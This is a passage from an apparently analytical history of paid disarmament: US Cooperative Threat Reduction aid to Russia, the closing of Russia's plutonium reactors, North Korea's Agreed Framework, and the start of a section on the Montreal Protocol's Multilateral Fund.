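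The United States also needed Russia's consent to work there. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed an "umbrella agreement" on 17 June 1992, which covered customs, the legal immunities of American staff and the right to examine how Russia used the aid. Under it, the Pentagon made implementing agreements with particular Russian agencies, which the two sides usually amended each year to add money. In July 1992, GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) found no shortage of funds, because most of the $400 million had not yet been assigned to projects. Congress had to extend the authority to spend that money, and added another $400 million for 1993.

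### How a project ran

Projects began with a Russian request. *With Courage and Persistence*, the programme's official history (Harahan 2014), describes this as a founding principle. For missiles and submarines, the requests followed from START I, and the aid was meant to help Russia meet its treaty obligations.

Crews then drained the liquid-fuelled missiles and sent the fuel by rail to military storage tanks. The empty missiles went to plants such as the one at Surovatikha, in the Nizhny Novgorod region, where the programme had installed machinery for cutting up airframes. Solid fuel cannot be drained, so START I let Russia burn or blow up the rocket stages with the fuel still in them. Workers then had to crush, flatten, cut in two or blow up any empty motor casings so that nobody could reuse them.

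By 2003 the two governments were recording each side's tasks in writing. For one type of missile, the Pentagon would design and build the storage facilities, and Russia would supply a timetable for delivering the missiles. Managers of the project to destroy the SS-24, a solid-fuelled missile carried by rail, aimed to finish by March 2008, with August 2008 as the latest acceptable date.

American checks on the aid were weaker than the treaty's rules on destruction. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, in *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002), explains that auditors examining how Russia used American equipment had to give 30 days' notice and could carry out no more than three examinations a year. They had no right to see rail records, which could have shown where a fuel container had been.

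### Why the help came in kind

In 1992 the Pentagon mostly shipped equipment such as cranes, cutting tools and vehicles. As the work grew more complicated, the Pentagon hired American contractors to help with the dismantling, and from 2001 five of them ran most projects with teams of subcontractors. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that by then most assistance went through contracts with American firms.

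The U.S. Code (2004) encouraged this by calling for the programme to use American technology and expertise where feasible, especially from private companies. Equipment is harder to embezzle than cash, and contracts for American companies probably helped keep Congress interested, as Bayer and Urpelainen's model of donors would predict.

This approach was slow. American contractors needed Russian signatures for customs clearance, tax exemption and access to military sites. According to a programme manager, Russia took more than 18 months to sign an agreement on transporting and securing warheads because it did not want to reveal which storage sites it planned to close. When Moscow reorganised its ministries in 2004, equipment for a chemical weapons plant was stuck in customs.

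Sometimes equipment arrived but was not installed promptly. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for warhead stores. Russia's defence ministry said it would put up the fencing itself, but reportedly made little progress. Better alarms and monitoring equipment were also delayed because Americans could not enter the stores to plan the installation. The two governments reached agreements on access only in February 2003.

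Some of the delay came from inside the Russian government. In *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian major general, recalls Ukraine's deputy defence minister explaining in 2000 that he alone had handled customs, site access, contractors and money. In Russia, several ministries shared each project, and each had its own rules. A proposal to put one body in charge failed because, according to Dvorkin, no ministry wanted to lose a source of finance. The programme was useful, but its funding gave the ministries a small incentive to keep the arrangement that slowed the work.

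### Missiles, silos and submarines destroyed

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022) reproduces the programme's final scorecard, which gives the totals as of 31 May 2013. These include weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia.

| Item | Held around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
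| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

A "deactivated" warhead has not necessarily been destroyed. The programme paid to move these warheads by rail to sites where Russia would either store or dismantle them. The figures for missiles, silos and submarines are firmer, because people can watch such large objects being destroyed.

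Congress authorised about $8.8 billion for the Pentagon's programme from 1992 to 2012. Much of that went to American companies, although Dvorkin describes the full amount as money the four countries "received". Only about $2.4 billion went on eliminating long-range missiles, launchers, bombers and submarines. Most of the rest paid for warhead security, chemical weapons destruction and safer biological laboratories, so dividing the full budget by the number of missiles would greatly overstate the cost of scrapping one.

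It is harder to establish how much of this would have happened without the programme. START I already required Russia to remove many of these weapons. Dvorkin adds that the programme destroyed only missiles near the end of a service life that Russia had already extended. He says this to rebut Russians who thought the Americans were disarming their country, but it also means that most of the missiles would soon have gone out of service anyway.

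Still, a missile can leave service without being destroyed, and the money probably did help get missiles destroyed. Russia was desperately short of cash, and its requests for help increased after the rouble collapsed in 1998. Ukraine's SS-24s give some idea of what might have happened without the programme. In 2003 the Pentagon pulled out of a project to destroy them because it considered Ukraine's preferred method too risky. Years later it was still paying to store 160 of their rocket motors while Ukraine financed its own destruction plant.

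The case is stronger for work that START I did not cover. The programme improved security at 24 warhead storage sites and supported more than 600 train shipments of warheads. A government that couldn't pay its soldiers might well have put off buying alarms and armoured railcars. Nobody can count the thefts this prevented, but paying for security seems more likely to have changed events than paying to scrap an old missile that was already due to be removed.

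### The missing rocket fuel

Many Soviet missiles ran on heptyl, a liquid fuel. In 1993 Russia said its storage tanks were full and asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of the fuel. The Pentagon first offered incinerators, then decided on a plant that would turn the heptyl into commercial products. It hired the Thiokol Corporation in 1995 to build the plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

The plant was almost ready for testing in January 2002 when Russian space officials said that the heptyl was gone. Russia had used it in its space programme, especially in the Proton rockets that launch commercial satellites. From 1995 to June 2002 Russia launched 102 heptyl-fuelled rockets, which burned about 12,500 tonnes, and engine tests could have consumed much more.

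Heptyl seemed like waste when the two sides made their plans, because Russia's launches of heptyl-fuelled rockets had fallen from 34 in 1990 to 20 in 1992. In September 1993, within weeks of signing the agreement on missile disposal, the United States also signed one that let Russia sell commercial launches abroad. By 1996 the launch business was picking up and Russia no longer made new heptyl, so the existing fuel was valuable again. One part of the US government had helped open the launch market while another paid to dispose of the fuel.

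Russian officials had warned the Pentagon in December 1992 that they would use some of the fuel for launches, though they put the amount at only 3,000 tonnes. No project plan listed this possibility as a risk. The Russian agency that dealt with the Americans did not own the fuel. The defence ministry owned it and sold it to the company that built the rockets. The agency's project manager told auditors that he had learned of this only in December 2001.

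The Inspector General found that the agreements never obliged Russia to hand over any heptyl and provided no remedy if it didn't. American inspectors had no right to look inside the storage tanks. They checked the serial numbers on containers that the United States had supplied and relied on Russian statements about the contents. The unused facilities cost $95.5 million, including the design of a second plant for the oxidiser that burns with the fuel. Railcars, containers and transport cost at least another $41.7 million. American officials later estimated that the valuable parts of the heptyl plant would sell for about $3 million.

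### A missile-motor plant without land

The Pentagon's other large failure was a project to dispose of solid-fuel motors. In April 1997 it gave Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract for a plant in Perm that would burn the fuel from 916 motors in a closed chamber. Local people objected on environmental grounds, and in February 1998 the two governments moved the project to Votkinsk, where people also objected. Design work continued for almost five more years. Russian officials promised the land by September 2002, then wrote in January 2003 that the regional government had refused to provide it.

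By then the United States had spent $99.7 million, the same office reported in *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2003). The agreement did not specify who had to obtain the land, and the Pentagon had contracted for the whole plant instead of paying for it in stages. National governments can easily overlook a local veto when they negotiate with each other. The Russian government could promise to destroy the motors, but it could not, or would not, force a region to accept the smoke.

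START I still required Russia to destroy the motors. The replacement plan was to spend about $44.9 million on temporary storage and on improving Russia's own capacity to burn the motors. The Pentagon also agreed to reimburse Russia only after it had burned the fuel. This is a much better form of conditionality than building a plant and hoping for deliveries, because the payer owes nothing for a missile that is never delivered. But the recipient has to find the cash first, which would have been difficult for Russia in 1993.

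Both failures also had causes in Washington. From 1998 to 2003 the Pentagon left key posts empty in the office that should have supervised the projects, and policy staff without the right training filled in. After 2003 managers had to win approval before each new phase, and either government could halt work if the other broke its written commitments. In 2004 the Pentagon used this power to stop new construction at a chemical weapons plant for about three months, until Russia dropped its demand for unnecessary changes to a boiler house.

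Access remained a problem even with a better contract. The United States spent about $335 million on a store at Mayak for plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads, and finished it in December 2003. After more than ten years of talks, Russia had still not agreed to let Americans monitor what went in. The United States had given up its best means of getting an agreement when it handed over the finished building, and Russia began loading the store in July 2006 without one.

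### Nerve agent at Shchuch'ye

Russia declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world, and agreed under the Chemical Weapons Convention to destroy them by 2007, but said it could not afford to. Germany led a European group that built a plant at Gorny to destroy blister agents. The United States took responsibility for a plant at Shchuch'ye, in western Siberia, to destroy some 5,450 tonnes of nerve agent in bombs and shells.

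The Shchuch'ye plant caused the programme's longest political fight. In the debate over the 1999 budget, the House of Representatives argued that the chemical weapons were more of an environmental problem for Russia than a threat to Americans. If so, the United States had no reason to pay for their destruction. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), which covered Shchuch'ye and Mayak, was subtitled "Effort to Reduce Russian Arsenals May Cost More, Achieve Less Than Planned". Congress then banned further money for the plant in the 2000 and 2001 budgets. The Congressional Research Service dates the return of funding to 2002, while GAO says the halt lasted until Congress granted a waiver for 2004. Construction began in March 2003.

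Congress also wanted others to share the cost. It asked the President to certify that Russia would put in at least $25 million a year and that other countries would contribute. By December 2003 six countries had given a total of $69 million, while Congress had authorised $200 million for 2004 alone. The House tried to limit most American funding to twice what other countries gave, but the final bill left this out. The limit might have discouraged free-riding, but it might also have delayed the plant further if other countries had remained reluctant to contribute.

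GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006), a separate report on the plant, said its estimated cost had risen by about $250 million, from $750 million to more than $1 billion. The plant was due to open in 2006 but did not start work until March 2009. By September 2011 it had destroyed 2,365 tonnes of nerve agent, a little over two-fifths of the amount it was built to destroy. According to Harahan's history, the programme as a whole had destroyed more than 4,129 tonnes of chemical weapons by early 2014.

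The plant served its purpose, unlike those at Krasnoyarsk and Votkinsk, but it was meant to handle only about 14 percent of Russia's stockpile. Conditions that Congress had added to protect American money partly caused the delays. Each condition was reasonable, but together they kept nerve agent in storage for several extra years, even though the United States was paying to destroy it because somebody might steal it.

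### Paying scientists to stay

Dismantling missiles did not remove the knowledge of how to build them. Soviet weapons scientists had enjoyed good pay and prestige in closed cities, but in the early 1990s many lost their jobs or went months without wages, raising fears that some would work for foreign weapons programmes. In late 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to fund peaceful research by these scientists. A similar centre in Kyiv followed in 1993.

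By early 2010 the Moscow centre had awarded $836.5 million in grants, which supported more than 70,000 scientists. That is about $12,000 each over some fifteen years, and institutes kept part of it for administration. Most spent fewer than 50 days a year on the grants and otherwise worked at their usual jobs. According to the State Department, about half were senior researchers, which suggests that the money reached many of the people it was meant for.

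A 1995 GAO study found that some of the scientists who received grants might still be working at weapons institutes. Critics concluded that the United States was helping to fund Russian weapons research. The State Department answered that the grants were supposed to supplement the scientists' wages, not replace them, and it later tightened its audits to ensure the money paid only for the agreed projects. An audit can confirm that a physicist spent 40 days on a civilian project, but not whether the institute would have kept him on for the other days without the foreign money. Paying scientists therefore raises the same fungibility problem as paying to dismantle missiles.

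Paying weapons scientists to stay put is also different from paying for new careers. The *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, from Senator Lugar's office, claims that the science centres engaged 58,000 former weapons scientists in peaceful work. A separate Energy Department programme, meant to create commercial jobs, counted 2,300 new high-tech jobs. The centres looked for companies to take over some of the funding, but contributions from their partners fell from $31 million in 2002 to $9.5 million in 2009.

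The grants may still have worked. A scientist with a modest income, foreign colleagues and the prospect of another grant has less reason to leave for Iran or North Korea. But the funders could not erase what he knew, so they had to keep paying for as long as he might be tempted to leave. Russia announced in August 2010 that it would withdraw from the Moscow centre.

### Did the aid pay for new weapons?

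The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, made the harshest case against the programme in its early years. It argued that the programme had achieved very little and had strayed into housing retired officers and converting arms factories. It also argued that the aid had eased pressure on the Russian military's budget, which freed money for modernisation and the war in Chechnya. Cato wanted Congress to end the funding.

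These charges partly conflict. Money that the Pentagon had not yet spent could not have freed up Russian funds, and Cato itself suggested that the lack of progress "may be a blessing". Congress agreed with the criticism of the side projects. In the mid-1990s it banned spending on officers' housing and environmental clean-up, and the programme concentrated on weapons.

The aid freed Russian money only to the extent that it paid for demolition Russia would otherwise have funded itself, so the more extra demolition the programme achieved, the less money it can have freed. If Russia would have scrapped every missile at its own expense, the aid freed its full value and destroyed no extra missiles. If Russia would have left them all to rust, the aid freed nothing and all the demolition was extra. If Russia would have paid to scrap three missiles in every ten, the aid freed Russian money equal to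 three-tenths of its value.

In the 1990s Russia was probably closer to leaving its missiles to rust than to paying for their demolition, because it had too little money even for wages. That became less true as its economy recovered. During George W. Bush's first term, Republicans argued that a country able to modernise its nuclear forces could pay to scrap its old missiles. The administration cut the programme's funding by nearly 10 percent for 2002. Spending soon recovered, mainly because the attacks of September 2001 had made the theft of weapons seem a more urgent danger than the number of Russian missiles.

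Defenders of the programme mostly didn't deny that it might free some Russian money for other uses. William Perry, a former defence secretary, called it "defense by other means". On that view, the programme was worth the cost if it made Americans safer, whatever else Russia then bought. This argument is convincing for a poorly guarded warhead, but much less so for a worn-out missile that Russia had both the duty and the money to destroy.

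The heptyl affair is the clearest documented example of what Cato feared, although it involved fuel instead of cash. The United States paid to drain missiles and carry their fuel away, and Russia then sold that fuel for commercial launches. The Inspector General recommended asking Russia to put the proceeds into the programme. Defenders called the affair an exception in a programme that had by then spent more than $4 billion. That is fair as a judgement on waste, since most projects destroyed what they were meant to destroy, but the aid could have freed Russian money for other uses even if every project had gone perfectly.

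### Why Russia ended the arrangement

In October 2012 Russia refused to renew the umbrella agreement, saying the American proposal was "not consistent with our ideas" about cooperation. Dvorkin links the decision to Russia's years of high income and its wish for a larger role in the world. Some senior officials had long complained about waste and found it humiliating to have Americans at military sites. Moscow instead proposed an equal partnership in which the two countries would help others with nuclear security.

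A change in Russia's participation constraint can explain the refusal. In 1992 Russia could not have done the work alone, so it put up with foreign inspectors and contractors. By 2012 the aid was worth much less to it, while the intrusion was just as unwelcome. The United States could have offered more money or asked for less access, but it would have been hard to justify paying more to a country that could fund the work itself.

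Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on a narrower arrangement in June 2013, days before the old one expired. American help with nuclear security continued, but joint work on dismantling missiles, bombers and chemical weapons stopped, and Russia took over the cost. The two countries suspended their cooperation in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and Dvorkin dates its complete end to a decision announced late that year. The dismantled missiles were not rebuilt, but the warhead stores still needed guards and maintenance, which from then on depended entirely on Russia.

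### Albania and the programme after Russia

In 2004 Congress allowed the programme to work outside the former Soviet Union. The first case was Albania, which had found a stock of chemical weapons and asked for American help in destroying it. The aid began in 2005, and Albania announced on 19 July 2007 that it had destroyed the stockpile, before the plant at Shchuch'ye had opened.

Albania's stock was far smaller than Russia's, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But Albania also wanted the weapons gone and had no remaining arsenal to hide from the inspectors, so it avoided the main causes of delay in Russia. The case suggests that cooperative assistance works fastest when a holder has already decided to give something up and lacks only the means, but it offers little evidence about how to persuade a holder that hasn't.

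The programme later helped to destroy chemical weapons from Libya and Syria, but most of its money moved away from demolition. In the budget request for 2013, $276 million of the $519 million was for work on dangerous pathogens and only $68 million for eliminating missiles and other long-range arms. By 2022 the programme was operating in more than 30 countries, where it mainly secured laboratories and helped governments to watch their borders. In 2014 Russia seized two laboratories in Ukraine that the programme had upgraded, and it later spread propaganda that the American-backed safety work in Ukraine was a secret biological weapons programme.

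## Replacing plutonium reactors in Russia and North Korea

Shutting down a reactor, unlike scrapping a missile, can leave a city without heat. In the 1990s the United States made separate agreements with Russia and North Korea to end plutonium production by supplying another source of energy. Russia shut its last three production reactors ten years later than it had first promised, after the United States had agreed to pay for coal-fired replacements. North Korea froze its reactors for eight years in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. It then restarted its old reactor and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

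### Why the Russian reactors kept running

All reactors fuelled with uranium make some plutonium, but production reactors make the kind best suited to weapons. The Soviet Union built 13 of them, and by the end of 1992 only three still ran, all in closed Siberian cities: ADE-4 and ADE-5 at Seversk, and ADE-2 inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk. GAO put the three reactors' output at up to 1.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for about 300 weapons.

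Russia had no use for the plutonium, and according to The Moscow Times' *Plutonium Reactor Is Closed*, the Defence Ministry stopped buying it soon after the Soviet Union broke up. But nearly 300,000 people depended on the reactors for heat, in cities where winter temperatures can fall to minus 40 degrees. The reactors at Seversk supplied about 70 percent of the residents' heat and electricity, with more sold to neighbouring Tomsk. ADE-2 supplied 60 percent of Zheleznogorsk's heat and 98 percent of its electricity. The Russian nuclear regulator told GAO that it would keep renewing the reactors' licences every year unless there was a "calamity".

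Russia could not leave the plutonium in the used fuel, because the fuel's thin aluminium casing starts to leak after a year or so in water. *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors*, by the former White House advisers von Hippel and Bunn, explains that the designers had meant the fuel to last a few months and then dissolve easily in acid. Each reactor discharged about 1,000 tonnes of it a year. Russia could not turn the reactors off, so it kept separating plutonium it did not want.

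### The search for a cheap replacement

The American effort began in 1993, when Evgeny Velikhov, director of a Russian nuclear institute, suggested that a maker of bomber engines could switch to building gas turbines for power stations. His hopeful estimate was that the retooling would cost about $25 million, and he expected Gazprom, the Russian gas company, to pay for installing the turbines. In June 1994 the two governments agreed that Russia would close the reactors by 2000 and that the United States would help it "identify" other sources of energy.

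But Gazprom wanted the United States to pay for the turbines and pipelines, which would cost around $360 million. Zheleznogorsk had no gas option and would need a coal plant costing another $300 million. Later estimates for the two cities reached $1 billion. The governments could not agree on who would pay, so the 1994 agreement never took effect.

They turned instead to converting the reactors. A more durable fuel would let Russia store the used rods without extracting plutonium from them, while the cities kept their heat. The estimated cost was $160 million, of which the United States would pay half, and a new agreement in 1997 adopted this plan. It fell apart for several reasons:

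- The American share rose from $80 million to $335 million by the end of 1999. The total had doubled, and after the financial crash of 1998 Russia said it could not pay its half.
- The project's managers chose fuel made of weapon-grade uranium, which is easier to turn into a bomb than plutonium is. Each year the plan would have sent hundreds of thousands of pocket-sized pieces of it across Siberia.
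- Alexander Dmitriev, a Russian regulator who had once run the Seversk reactors, feared that the new core would develop hot spots, and he did not license it.

The reactors were also very old. *U.S., Russia Reassess Reactor Conversion Agreement* (Bleek) describes a warning from Russian regulators that conversion could lead to an accident like Chernobyl. Even a successful conversion might have kept the heat on for only a few more years, and Russia's atomic energy ministry would have had to replace the reactors after the American money was gone. In the winter of 1999–2000, the ministry asked to go back to conventional power plants, which it priced at $230 million, making them look cheaper than conversion.

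By 2001 the United States had spent about $42.5 million on studying how to convert the reactors. An official complained to Bellona, an environmental group, of "a fundamentally flawed approach" in which the Americans could review Russia's costs and schedule but had to rely on Russia to produce them.

### Two coal-fired plants

Congress had let the Pentagon pay for work on the reactors but then barred it from paying for fossil-fuel plants. The programme moved to the Department of Energy in December 2002. Under a March 2003 agreement, the United States would refurbish an old coal plant at Seversk and build a new one at Zheleznogorsk. Russia would run the plants, buy their coal, and close the reactors as soon as the replacements could supply enough heat and power.

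The first estimate was $466 million, based on Russian figures that nobody in Washington had checked. By 2004 officials thought the total might reach $1 billion, partly because much of the Seversk design turned out to be incomplete. Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor* cites earlier reports that the United States gave $728 million for the Zheleznogorsk plant alone, against an original estimate of $295 million. In June 2005 NNSA (2005), the Energy Department branch in charge, counted only about $28.3 million from other countries, including $20 million from Britain and $7.4 million from Canada.

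The United States had chosen not to ask Russia to share the construction costs, because it feared that an unreliable Russian budget would delay the closures. GAO objected that Russia therefore had little reason to keep costs down, and that it would receive power plants it would otherwise have had to buy. Measured by incremental cost, the United States overpaid, because the reactors were already twice as old as their designers had intended and would have needed replacing soon anyway. But each year of argument over the bill could have produced another tonne of plutonium, and the State Department thought speed mattered more than a fairer split. This seems right to me only if not asking Russia to share the costs did speed up the closures, and the evidence for that is mixed.

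### How Russia closed the reactors

The ministry wanted new power plants much more than any other help. In 2003 American and Russian officials worked out ways to cut plutonium output by up to a quarter until the plants were finished, chiefly by keeping the reactors off for longer each summer. Russian reactor staff said this would be easy, but the ministry rejected the idea as a waste of effort and asked the Americans to finish the plants faster. It also refused $21 million of safety improvements after a dispute over how much personal information American workers had to give Russian security officials.

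GAO saw these refusals as a sign of weak commitment to ending plutonium production. The Energy and State Departments blamed Russian worries about letting foreigners into the reactors. Both explanations may be true, but neither problem stopped the programme, because Russia could get its new heating only by cooperating with the closures. The Americans also rejected some Russian requests for safety work, such as better coolant pipes, because the improvements might have prolonged the reactors' lives.

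Job losses were a more serious obstacle. A Russian deputy minister predicted that closing the reactors would eliminate 5,000 to 7,000 jobs at Zheleznogorsk and almost as many at Seversk, and GAO worried that Russia might run the reactors longer to protect those jobs. In 2004, the Energy Department had no plan for these workers, and new boilers would not provide jobs for them.

| Reactor | City | Deadline in the 2003 agreement | Final shutdown |
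|---|---|---|---|
| ADE-4 | Seversk | End of 2005 | 20 April 2008 |
| ADE-5 | Seversk | End of 2005 | 5 June 2008 |
| ADE-2 | Zheleznogorsk | End of 2006 | 15 April 2010 |

The Seversk dates come from International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia ends plutonium production in Seversk* (2008). The reactors closed as replacement heat became available. ADE-4 stopped a few months after a new fossil-fuelled boiler replaced its heat, according to World Nuclear News' *One plutonium producer closed, another in June*. ADE-2 stopped in May 2009, at first only for maintenance. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009) reported that Russia could restart it in September if the new plant was not ready.

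From 1994 until they closed, the three reactors made 18 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010). Russia stored this plutonium and did not use it in weapons. At GAO's rate of 300 weapons for 1.2 tonnes, it is enough for about 4,500 weapons. The programme ended production but did not reduce the stock. A separate agreement from 2000 was supposed to turn surplus weapons plutonium into fuel for civilian reactors, but it is suspended. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) describes the material covered by that agreement as in "passive storage".

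### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea's one working reactor, at Yongbyon, could generate only about 5 megawatts of electricity. The country was building two larger ones, of 50 and 200 megawatts. All three used natural uranium and graphite, which suited them to making plutonium for weapons. In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 used fuel rods from the small reactor, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped restart talks, and on 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

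| Stage | North Korea's part | The part of the United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Freeze the reactors and the plant that extracts plutonium | |
| First three months | Ease barriers to trade | Begin oil deliveries and ease barriers to trade |
| During construction | Keep the freeze under international inspection and leave the used rods unprocessed | Supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor is ready |
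| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Let inspectors settle how much plutonium it had made in the past | Complete a significant part of the new reactors |
| By the end of construction | Finish dismantling the old reactors | Finish two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 |

Light-water reactors, the usual type in commercial power stations, also make plutonium. But operators have to shut them down to remove the fuel, and inspectors can easily notice a shutdown. North Korea would also have had to import the fuel. The two new reactors would have supplied about 2,000 megawatts, almost eight times as much as the three that North Korea was giving up.

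The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to build the reactors and deliver the oil. The European Union joined its board in 1997. The reactors had a budget of $4.6 billion, of which South Korea promised 70 percent and Japan the equivalent of $1 billion, while the United States took the lead on the oil. Formally, the reactors were a loan that North Korea would repay without interest over 20 years after completion, though few people can have expected it to do so.

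### Delays on both sides

North Korea at first refused a South Korean reactor design, and did not sign a supply contract with KEDO until December 1995. In 1996 a North Korean submarine ran aground in the South, which stopped work on the project for months. KEDO broke ground in August 1997. In 1998 Japan suspended its support after North Korea fired a rocket over Japanese territory. KEDO also brought in workers from Uzbekistan after a quarrel over wages. The builders poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, though both reactors were supposed to be finished in 2003.

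The oil was often late as well. Republicans who disliked the agreement won control of Congress less than three weeks after it was signed. They never cut off funding entirely, but they limited it and added conditions, and KEDO went into debt to buy fuel. The United States did not lift most of its trade restrictions until 2000. In early 2002 President George W. Bush, who had just named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil", declined to certify that it was keeping the agreement, but he waived the certification requirement so that payments could continue.

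In October 2002 James Kelly, an American diplomat, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a way to make a bomb without plutonium. The Americans said the North Koreans admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted the small reactor in February. KEDO suspended construction later that year and abandoned the project in 2006. By then its members had spent around $1.5 billion on the two reactors, most of it South Korean money.

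### What the freeze prevented

In November 2002, the CIA told Congress it estimated that the small reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year and that the 8,000 stored rods held enough for several weapons. It estimated that the two larger reactors, if North Korea finished them, could make about 275 kilograms a year. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. By that measure, the eight-year freeze prevented the small reactor from making about six bombs' worth of plutonium and delayed the extraction of several more bombs' worth from the rods, while the two larger reactors could have supplied more than 30 bombs a year.

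That last figure depends on North Korea finishing the reactors, which it might have lacked the money and materials to do. Still, the freeze had a lasting effect on the reactors. When the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited Yongbyon in January 2004, he found the 50-megawatt reactor badly decayed, and North Korea never completed either one. But the pond that had held the stored rods was empty, and North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium within months of the collapse.

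### Who broke the agreement

Critics of the Agreed Framework say that North Korea cheated, and it appears to have done so, although the scale of the cheating in 2002 remains uncertain. The agreement dealt mainly with plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president during the dispute, later wrote that the scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American intelligence officials said in 2007 that they had become less sure how far the programme had got by 2002. But in 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a modern enrichment hall that it could hardly have built from nothing in a year or two.

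Others emphasise that the United States and its partners delivered late. North Korea had shut its reactor at the start and received a building site, irregular oil deliveries and very little of the promised normal diplomatic relationship. On this account, it turned to enrichment as insurance against a partner that was losing interest. The timing does not show whether the delays led to enrichment, because North Korea's dealings with Khan seem to have grown in the same years. North Korea also caused some of the delays.

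A third explanation is that the agreement left the hardest steps to the end. North Korea kept the reactor, the extraction plant and the rods, so it could reverse the freeze in weeks. As long as it kept them, the payers could put off the expensive parts of the new reactors. Inspectors expected to need three or four years to work out North Korea's past production, but the agreement did not require that work to begin until much of the construction was complete. I find this account the most persuasive because it explains why both sides could hedge so easily. It does not show that a better agreement was available, since North Korea might well have refused to dismantle anything in 1994, and a reversible freeze was much better than none.

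The decision to stop the oil shipments is harder to defend. It was a response to a uranium programme that, according to the CIA, might produce weapons material by the middle of the decade, but it freed plutonium that North Korea could use within months. Still, any American government would have struggled to keep paying a partner it had just accused of cheating, especially with that Congress.

### Replacing a by-product and replacing a purpose

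Russia was still running its plutonium reactors because they supplied heat, which a coal-fired boiler could provide instead. It already held about 160 tonnes of plutonium, so another tonne a year added nothing to its security. North Korea's Yongbyon reactor produced very little electricity. Its main value was its plutonium, which gave a poor and isolated government a possible deterrent and something to bargain with. The new reactors would have produced many times more electricity, though North Korea's weak grid could not have carried their full output without major repairs, but they were no substitute for a weapon. The Agreed Framework also promised an American assurance against nuclear attack and a path to diplomatic relations. These came closer to meeting the government's real need, but they were the parts of the deal that Washington could most easily delay or withdraw.

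North Korea's eight-year freeze is consistent with two motives. The country may have wanted better relations with Washington enough to give up the bomb for them, or it may have been content to collect oil while keeping the option to build one.

Because of this difference in purpose, reversibility mattered more in North Korea, which had a reason to restart its reactor and was left able to do so by the agreement. Russia could also have restarted ADE-2 in 2009, and some American supporters of conversion had feared that the ministry would run the old reactors alongside the new plants. Von Hippel and Bunn thought this very unlikely, because running them was expensive and nobody needed the output. The Russian closures have held even though relations between Russia and the United States have since collapsed, and Rosatom's *MCP* says it decommissioned ADE-2's two older neighbours in place in 2023.

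Congress was an unreliable payer in both cases. Its ban on Pentagon money held up the Russian coal plants, but the Energy Department had received $186.9 million for the programme by the end of 2003, more than it could yet spend. Legislators could see progress toward a physical result, and the money continued until around the time the last reactor closed. Congress had to approve the North Korean oil every year, and most members disliked the deal. Once a shipment had been burned, the only result was that the reactor remained shut down.

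## The Multilateral Fund: the bargain of 1990 and the pricing of claims

The reactor agreements covered a few sites in two countries, but factories worldwide used ozone-depleting chemicals, and any country with a chemical industry could make them. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries to stop making and using these chemicals. The Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries by June 2026, at a cost of about $4.5 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. With so many claims, the Fund's members could not haggle over each one as the United States and Russia had with Ukraine, so they needed rules for what giving up a technology ought to cost.

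### What the treaty restricted, and who stayed out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow bubbles into insulating foam and propel sprays. In the early 1970s scientists began to warn that the gases could damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its first controls required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

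The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Governments can therefore track consumption by monitoring a few chemical plants and their own customs posts, without inspecting refrigerators.

Developing countries that used little per head, called Article 5 countries after the article that defines them, had ten more years before the controls applied. They could increase their use during this grace period, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

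China and India stayed out all the same. They used few CFCs in 1987, but they had more than a third of the world's people, most of whom did not yet own a refrigerator. If they had met the demand for refrigerators with CFCs, they could have cancelled much of the reduction elsewhere. Their governments objected that industrialised countries had caused nearly all the damage, and that Western companies owned the patents on many of the substitutes. The 1987 treaty encouraged its members to help developing countries with finance and technology, but did not oblige anyone to pay a particular sum.

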